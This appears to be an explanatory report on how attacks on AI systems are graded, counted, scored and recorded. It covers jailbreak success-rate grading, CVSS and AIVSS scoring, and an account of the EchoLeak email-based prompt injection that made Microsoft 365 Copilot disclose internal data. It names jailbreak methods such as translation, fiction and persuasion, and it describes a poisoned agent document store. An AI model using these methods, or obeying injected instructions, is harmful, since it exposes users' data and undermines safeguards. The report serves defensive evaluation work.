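Researchers rarely have time to read every response, so they usually use a program to grade which attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues compared three graders. The first searches for refusal phrases and counts any response without them as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a language model that judges whether a response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the share of 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models) that each grader counted as a success.

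| Method | Phrase search | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight methods according to the phrase search and the classifier, but less successful than asking plainly according to the language model. The researchers read one model's response to each request under the translation method and found that in 31 of the 50, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, so the phrase search counts it as a success.

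*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March, describes a larger check, which compared the verdicts of four automated graders with human labels for 6,642 responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did slightly better than chance on average. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so using a panel of graders is not a reliable remedy. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate fell to last place once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

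These results probably understate accuracy over all responses, because people labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals that any grader should recognise. The errors still matter because a success rate counts the flagged responses.

A grader can also make one model look safer than another when it is equally accurate on both. On average, the rate it reports is:

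measured rate = (share of successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it catches 90% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, it will report a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the successes on the second model and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, it will report 46%. To detect such differences in the grader's errors, people have to label a sample of responses from each model and each kind of attack.

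Graders seem to do better on attacks against agents. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, human and language-model graders agreed closely on 200 examples (0.905, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This is probably because it is easier to tell whether an agent followed an injected instruction than whether an answer is harmful.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

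1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 2% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

Independence fails when something the attempts have in common determines the outcome. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for the fact that some harmful requests are easier to get through than others. An attacker who picks a new request at random each time still faces the formula above, with *p* as the average. An attacker who keeps trying the same request does not, as these invented cases show:

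| How an average of 2% could arise | Chance of success within 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 64% |
| Half the requests have a 4% chance and half have none | 44% |
| 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 2% |

CAISI's hijacking tests show the same pattern. With a success rate of 57% per attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, yet the success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%. Some of the attacker's tasks were much harder than others, and repeating a hard one helped less than the formula predicts. Attempts can also affect one another, since an attacker may learn from each failure or the defender may block the account after the third.

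*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack on a request as successful only if every attempt succeeds, rather than at least one. In ten independent attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 35% chance of succeeding every time. The stricter rule is more relevant to an attacker who will get a single chance.

### When no attempt succeeds

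If an attack fails in all 300 trials of a test, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 300 independent trials would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the usual 95% confidence level rules out only higher rates. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, a shortcut called the rule of three. At a 1% success rate, an agent that read 10,000 hostile emails would obey about 100 of them.

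The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 injected emails ten times each and none succeeds. If each email either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the repeat runs add little, and the tester effectively has 30 trials rather than 300. The rule then allows a success rate of up to 10% among emails of that kind. It gives no limit for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

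An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows that a perfect score can miss many successful requests. When they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests once, all three graders counted zero successes. They then sent each request 100 times with the default setting for randomness. The language-model grader counted successes on half the requests, and the phrase search counted them on all 50, although some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject.

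### Reasoning from an effect back to an attack

An investigator usually sees the effect first and has to work out whether an attack caused it. Suppose 1% of the shop's weeks contain an attack on its chatbot. Wrong refund answers rise noticeably in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. In 10,000 weeks, the shop would expect:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
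| Weeks with the rise | 80 | 495 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 weeks with a rise (14%) contain an attack. Seeing a rise makes an attack 14 times as likely as before, which is a good reason to check the logs. But an outdated page or a fault at the supplier is still the more likely explanation.

A more distinctive effect is much better evidence. If the chatbot starts sending customers to an unfamiliar bank account, which happens in only 0.1% of weeks without an attack, the probability of an attack rises to 89%.

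Investigators can combine evidence by multiplying odds. A rise in wrong answers is 16 times as likely in a week with an attack as in a week without one (80% ÷ 5%), so it changes the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 16:99. Suppose the logs also show a login from an unfamiliar country, which happens in 90% of weeks with an attack and 10% of weeks without one. This multiplies the odds by nine, to 144:99, or a probability of 59%. This is valid only if nothing except an attack links the login to the wrong answers. For example, an employee who carelessly edits the returns page while on holiday abroad would cause both.

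The starting figure of 1% is the weakest part of the calculation, because a company may have little idea how often attackers target its chatbot. If the true figure were 0.1%, the probability of an attack given the rise in wrong answers would be only 1.6%.

### Whether analysts code a case alike

A well-designed experiment can still end up under the wrong technique if analysts disagree about the code. Researchers often measure agreement between two people by Cohen's kappa:

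kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 90% of their decisions and chance alone would produce 70%, kappa is 0.67.

Results for ATT&CK are often close to this. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), Ryan, Noor and colleagues coded sentences from 83 incident reports and reached an average agreement of 0.68 across 114 techniques. Agreement stayed below their target of 0.7 for 49 of the techniques, even after they reviewed the sentences with low agreement. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers who checked existing ATT&CK codes reached a weighted kappa of 0.67.

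Statisticians conventionally call such scores "substantial" agreement, but the individual records can still look very different. In one example from *CTI-HAL* (2025), two analysts coded the same report on a suspected phishing campaign. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. They had 11 in common and agreed on 8 of those.

Some disagreement comes from overlapping definitions. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes disputes over techniques that look alike in network traffic, such as sending commands over the web and stealing data over it. Written rules for difficult cases probably help. *CTI2TTP* (2026) used such rules, trained its annotators with examples, and reached a kappa of 0.76 on one dataset.

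All these figures are for ATT&CK. Agreement on ATLAS codes could well be lower, because the choice between neighbouring entries often depends on who controlled the source of a hostile text, and an incident report may not include that information.

### Automated extraction

Software can read far more reports than analysts can, but it makes many mistakes. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated methods on 90 reports about three major attacks. Each method was given an F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of the correct techniques it finds. Even when the reports on each attack were pooled, the best scores were 78.6% for the SolarWinds attack and 54.9% for the XZ Utils attack. Up to a third of the misclassifications were between techniques with similar descriptions. These errors also affect defences, since the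 best method led to only 77.1% of the security controls that a correct list of techniques would have led to.

Ryan and colleagues tested seven open language models on single sentences, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.22. This task was harder than working from many reports on one attack, which gives a method several chances to find each technique. Both teams used open models that are now old, so a leading model of late 2026 might do considerably better.

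There is less evidence for research papers on AI attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) used language-model agents to extract attack techniques from 300 papers. Its reported kappa of 0.93 and F1 score, which rose from 0.71 to 0.87, measure the labelling of software vulnerabilities, not how accurately the agents read the papers. Anyone who builds a mapping this way should have a person check a random sample of the links against the original papers.

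### Why a filled matrix can mislead

Security teams often show coverage as a matrix, with a filled cell for each technique they cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products. The rules covered 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, which security staff are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25%.

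The same filled cell can also mean different things. The researchers looked at 37 specific threats, such as particular malware, that at least two products had rules for. Vendors sometimes gave the same behaviour different ATT&CK codes, so two products could detect the same threat and fill different cells. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, in some cases because the activity takes place on systems the products don't monitor, so an empty cell isn't always a failing.

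A matrix that links techniques to effects has similar problems. One cell might be filled because of a single run on an old model, and another because of controlled tests on ten models. A number in each cell, such as the count of controlled studies, would be more useful than a tick.

### What experts want researchers to study

In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. Each rated the areas they knew for importance and for the progress that $10 million could buy in two years. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Oversight and monitoring of agents came fourth. Eight areas scored as important but too difficult for that budget, including access control and supply-chain integrity, two conventional ways to keep attackers away from a model's components.

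The exact ranking is fragile because the top area, how abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from only three people. If one of them had given it 2 instead of 5, its average would have fallen to 4. The survey also defined importance by very severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses), so it gives little guidance on smaller, more common problems.

In April 2026 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a two-day meeting on securing AI systems at the request of the National Science Foundation. The agenda included sessions on threat modelling, adapting conventional security to AI, securing agents, and evaluation, with red-teaming methods and metrics among the topics. It doesn't show what the participants concluded. An issue paper on research priorities is to follow, and its possible topics include the limits of conventional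 cybersecurity models and weaknesses specific to AI.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, presents a broader agenda that the company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others. More than 20 experts advised on it. The agenda includes technical work, policy frameworks, and cooperation between governments and companies.

### A study that would fill a gap

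The link from a flood of requests, through an unreachable document store, to false answers is still only an inference. Researchers could test its second half in a copy of the system, under three conditions:

| Condition | What the chatbot receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The right pages, promptly | Untouched control |
| Slow | The right pages, after a long delay | Harmless change of similar size |
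| Cut off | No pages, after the same delay | Simulated attack |

The researchers would write 200 questions about the policies of an invented shop, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They would decide in advance to grade each reply as correct, wrong or declined, and to use the share of wrong replies as the main result. Each question would run ten times in each condition, in random order, on five models from different developers. The 30,000 replies would cost about $300 at one cent each. To check the automated grader, two people would label 600 replies, spread evenly over the models and conditions, without knowing which condition produced each one.

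The effect of losing the documents is the share of wrong replies in the cut-off condition minus the share in the slow condition. The researchers should base the margin of error for this difference on the 200 questions, because ten runs of one question are not independent. If a model answered none of the questions wrongly, it could still fail on up to about 1.5% of similar questions, by the rule of three.

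If the chatbots mostly decline to answer when cut off, customers lose some time but can ask a person instead. If they mostly invent a refund period, the main effect of the attack is false answers, which a monitor that checks only whether the chatbots are running would miss.

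## Rating harm and recording cases

The shop's false returns page caused 93 additional wrong answers per 100 refund questions. The resulting harm depends on how many customers ask, how many act on a wrong answer and how much each of them loses:

harm = additional wrong answers × share that customers act on × average loss

If 1,000 customers ask about refunds in a month, the page causes 930 additional wrong answers. If 2% of the customers who get those answers return something too late as a result and lose $80 each, the harm is about $1,500 a month. The shop can measure the additional wrong answers with a test, but it has to estimate the 2% and the $80 from complaints and sales records.

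### KDDI's map of effects and harms

An analyst has to identify a harm before estimating it. In *AI Security Map*, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) provide a long list of harms to consider. They work at KDDI Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company.

The map has two halves. The "information system aspect" contains nine properties an AI system should have: confidentiality, integrity, availability, explainability, fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. The "external influence aspect" contains 20 matters that affect people outside the system, such as privacy, copyright and medical care.

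The map ties 13 effects to the three classic security properties:

| Property | Effects |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Leaks of training data, personal information, model information or system prompts; reconstruction of training data |
| Integrity | Manipulated output for particular inputs; worse performance after data poisoning; manipulated output under particular conditions; harmful responses |
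| Availability | Misclassification, falling accuracy or manipulated output that degrades a service; heavy resource use that disrupts it |

Three of the four availability effects closely match integrity effects. The main difference is that the availability errors are bad enough to degrade the service, so an analyst could reasonably put the same backdoor under both properties. The other six properties have one effect each, such as biased output for fairness.

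The second half of the map lists 36 harms, arranged by who suffers them:

| Who is harmed | Harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, who use the AI system | 12 | False information, unfair treatment, financial loss |
| Non-consumers, who don't use it | 13 | Leaked personal information, copyright violations |
| Society | 9 | Damage to medical care or critical infrastructure |
| Providers of AI systems | 2 | Loss of reputation or money |

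These 36 entries contain only 31 different descriptions, because some harms appear under several groups. Unethical output, for example, appears under consumers, non-consumers and society.

Some harms follow directly from an effect, as when a leak of personal information violates someone's privacy. Others take several steps. An attacker might use prompt injection to take control of a chatbot and make it write disinformation, which then influences people who have never used it. The map also covers misuse of a system that works properly. For example, someone who gets a model to write malware benefits from the model's accuracy and availability.

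The relevant entries for the false returns page are misinformation and financial harm for consumers, and loss of money and reputation for the provider. The tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case moved most of the loss from the consumer to the provider, so an analyst should record who finally paid.

### Whether integrity matters most

Kato and colleagues conclude that integrity influences more of a system's other properties than any other property does. Their map covers confidentiality, integrity, availability and six other properties. In it, a breach of integrity can damage all six, while a breach of confidentiality or availability damages none of them directly. Help Net Security's *AI Security Map* repeated the conclusion as advice to heads of security, without mentioning that nobody had measured this influence.

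The finding comes largely from how the researchers defined integrity. Their definition requires both that nobody has tampered with the model and that "the AI outputs are as expected". Biased, inaccurate or dangerous outputs are rarely expected, so they nearly always count as integrity failures. If integrity meant only the absence of tampering, the map would lose several links, such as those from biased training data to unfair output and from hallucination to untrustworthy output, because neither cause requires tampering.

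The researchers also drew the links by hand from papers and guidelines, and other people might have drawn them differently. The map connects safety only to integrity, although a loss of availability, such as a hospital monitoring system that stops working, could also injure a patient. It lists integrity as a cause of nine of the 12 harms to consumers and availability as a cause of three. It lists confidentiality as a cause of none, although a leak of customers' bank details could clearly cost them money.

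Kato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the impacts. To test the claim about integrity, researchers could damage one property at a time in several working systems and measure the effect on the others. For now, the map is a useful checklist of harms but poor evidence for how to divide a security budget.

### What a CVSS score measures

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Scores run from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

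The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the flaw does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, which many records still use, the formula for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable system is:

base score = exploitability + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The score is rounded up to one decimal place and cannot exceed 10. Exploitability is about 3.89 for a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, without an account or any action by the victim. If such a flaw exposes a lot of data and causes no other loss, its score is 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.56, or 7.5. If all three losses are zero, the score is zero however easy the attack is.

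FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. The score describes the worst case without reference to any particular system, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. Users are supposed to adjust it for whether attackers are exploiting the flaw (threat metrics) and for their own circumstances (environmental metrics).

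### Where CVSS fits AI badly

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. An injected instruction that works once in 500 attempts could get the same score as one that works half the time. An assessor can rate the attack's complexity only as low or high, which is too coarse to show the difference.

The base score also leaves out the permissions each company gives its agent, which largely determine how much harm an injected instruction does. The environmental metrics cover some of this, but only if each company fills them in.

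Harmful content is the hardest case. Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write abusive text. Nobody has stolen data or interrupted the service, so an assessor could rate all three losses as zero. Another assessor might say that the model's behaviour has lost integrity. With the easiest exploitability, version 3.1 gives these results:

| Loss of integrity | Base score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
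| Low | 5.3 |
| High | 7.5 |

The assessors agree completely about what happened, and none of the three scores measures what the text does to the person who reads it.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other rating systems on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. Three language models rated every attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the models' reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the factors in these rating systems don't suit AI.

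The result is plausible, but the method could have produced some of it. Averaging reduces variation, and language models may give similar ratings to attacks that their training data barely covers. The researchers first tried the method on nine known software flaws, and the models' CVSS ratings matched the official ones on seven. This only weakly supports the models' ratings of attacks on AI, because the official ratings were public and the models may have seen them in training.

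### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP is developing a separate system for agents, called AIVSS. It starts from a CVSS version 4.0 base score and adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make an attack worse:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of its surroundings, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

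In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the document store of a company's public relations agent, and the agent then leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 3.06, which brings the final score to 8.9. Without the agent's features, the flaw would rate as medium.

The uplift can help a defender choose a fix. If most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools or adding human oversight, because patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much.

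The scores are less useful for setting priorities. Eight of OWASP's worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0. Three of the eight are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent, so those seven are tied.

The mitigation factor has the opposite problem. No flaw can score above 8.3 with partial safeguards or above 6.7 with strong ones, so the assessor's opinion of the safeguards can matter more than the flaw itself. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 scores 6.7 or less if the safeguards are strong. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

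AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of chance outcomes either. It raises an unpredictable agent's score but doesn't include the attack's measured success rate. An injection that nearly always fails against an unpredictable agent could therefore score higher than one that always works against a more predictable agent.

*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates v0.8 to 19 March 2026. The security company Spektion says that version was still current in mid-2026.

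### The case for keeping CVSS

Most security teams already use CVSS to decide what to patch, and a new score for AI would be hard to compare with the scores for everything else they run. Some complaints about CVSS apply only to the base score. FIRST strongly recommends adding the threat and environmental metrics, and the environmental metrics can reflect an agent's permissions. Version 4.0 also rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, which suits an agent whose mistakes spread through its tools. Calculating an AIVSS score requires a CVSS score anyway.

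These arguments are convincing for product flaws, such as an assistant that leaks private documents, but they don't help with success rates or harmful content. A sensible compromise is to keep CVSS for product flaws, report the measured success rate and the agent's permissions beside it, and describe harmful content in words instead of scoring it.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a numerical score. Its users answer a short series of questions, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, to decide how urgently to act. OWASP's team is working on a version that covers AI agents, for use alongside AIVSS.

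### What the databases store

An analyst who wants to learn from earlier cases can consult several public collections, each of which treats something different as a case.

| Collection | What one entry describes | Main fields | Closest field to a model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a product | Product, versions, type of weakness, severity | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
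| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness in a model, dataset or system | Description, type of risk, stage of development | A category such as bias or poor accuracy |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm | Date, system, deployer, harmed parties | Cause of failure, which is optional |
| ATLAS case studies | An attack or a demonstration of one | Techniques and tactics in order | Free-text description of a step |

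CVE records suit flaws in applications better than model behaviour. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get a CVE number. The working group behind the playbook said most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models.

Even finding the AI cases among CVE records takes work. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and flaws unrelated to AI.

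AVID covers a wider range of problems but is small. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on AVID's website, and only two of the reports were from 2025. One of these describes a model that rates the sentiment of "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Nobody attacked the model, so the entry would not belong in ATLAS, but it describes the model's behaviour more precisely than most CVE records do.

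The AI Incident Database is much larger. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, so counting reports would greatly overstate the number of cases. Its basic fields are nearly always complete, but the fields for type of harm, attacker's intent and cause of failure are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. A chart of incidents by attacker's intent would therefore depend partly on which entries contributors had classified.

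None of the four collections, including ATLAS case studies, has a main field for a baseline, the attack success rate, the number of attempts, the component that the attacker reached, the agent's permissions or the safeguards that were on. Some entries contain these facts in their text, but a researcher would have to read each entry to find them. Without these facts, an analyst can count cases but can't compare the size of their effects.

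### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to make it disclose internal data, and reported the flaw to Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim waited for a fix before publishing. Microsoft repaired its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, nicknamed EchoLeak.

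The technique was indirect prompt injection, which ATLAS lists as the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could carry out the attack with a single email, without the victim clicking on anything.

The official record for EchoLeak is less specific. The copy in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerability records, calls the flaw "Ai command injection" and assigns it to CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws. An earlier copy from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), assigns it to CWE-77, for command injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists a closer match, CWE-1427, for products whose prompts don't let the model tell users' input from developers' instructions. A record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a service for storing code, uses that category. A search for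 CWE-1427 to count prompt injections would therefore find GitLab's flaw but miss EchoLeak.

The component attacked was the material Copilot read, to which an attacker could add an email. None of these accounts mentions a change to the weights or the system prompt. The effect was the disclosure to an outsider of data such as documents and chat histories. The baseline rate of such disclosure was presumably close to zero. The official record doesn't include a success rate for the attack.

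EchoLeak's possible harms include privacy violations and the loss of business secrets. No actual harm is on record, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstrated attack.

Microsoft and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, scored the flaw differently under CVSS 3.1:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
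| Affects systems beyond the vulnerable one | Yes | No |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

Microsoft and NVD disagreed on only two judgements. NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had agreed with Microsoft only about the other systems, and 8.2 if it had agreed only about integrity. Microsoft also recorded that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed, which lowers its 9.3 to 8.1 under the version 3.1 formula. A report that gives "the CVSS score" of EchoLeak could therefore mean 9.3, 8.1 or 7.5. AIVSS can't resolve this ambiguity, because it requires a version 4.0 score and the record has none.

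Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that used EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation on 14 June 2025, three days after the record appeared, and Field Effect also reported no evidence of real attacks. This is good evidence that no attack was known at the time, but one could have gone unnoticed.

Some descriptions suggest that attackers have used the flaw more than the evidence supports. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's study calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning it worked on a product in use. The security company Aviatrix lists it as "exploited in the wild", which contradicts CISA's entry. Aviatrix also assigns it ATT&CK codes for guessing passwords and for a victim clicking a malicious link, although Microsoft and NVD rated the attack as needing no account and no action by the victim.

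Automated forecasts can also mislead. EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, GCVE showed an EPSS score of 7.17% for EchoLeak, higher than the scores of about 94% of flaws, even though Microsoft had repaired the service a year and a half earlier.

### A record template

A short record can prevent most of these mistakes:

| Field | What to enter | Error it prevents |
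|---|---|---|
| Sources | Who reported each fact, and when | Treating an old exploitation status as current |
| System | Product, model that answered, version, tools and permissions | Blaming the wrong model |
| Technique | Catalogue, release and code | Mistaking a change in the catalogue for a change in attacks |
| Component | What the attacker could read, change or run | Retraining a model to fix a bad document |
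| Effect | Behaviour, triggering condition and duration | Recording what the attacker wanted as what happened |
| Size | Rates with and without the attack, attempts, and what counted as success | Crediting the attack with errors the system already made |
| Harm | Who lost what, marked as observed or possible | Adding possible losses to real ones |
| Severity | Score, CVSS version, full list of ratings, and who assigned them | Comparing scores that rest on different judgements |
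| Evidence | Observed, demonstrated or inferred, for each link | Reading "real-world" as "used by criminals" |
| Status | Whether someone has fixed the flaw, and when | Treating a repaired flaw as a current risk |

Analysts should write "unknown" when they don't have a fact, because a later reader may take an empty field to mean "none". An analyst working from EchoLeak's official record would have to write "unknown" in several fields, including the success rate, the number of attempts and the model that Copilot was using. Microsoft's entry for the affected version is only a dash. If researchers tried a similar attack on Copilot today and it failed, they couldn't tell from the record whether Microsoft had improved the model, the filters around it or both.
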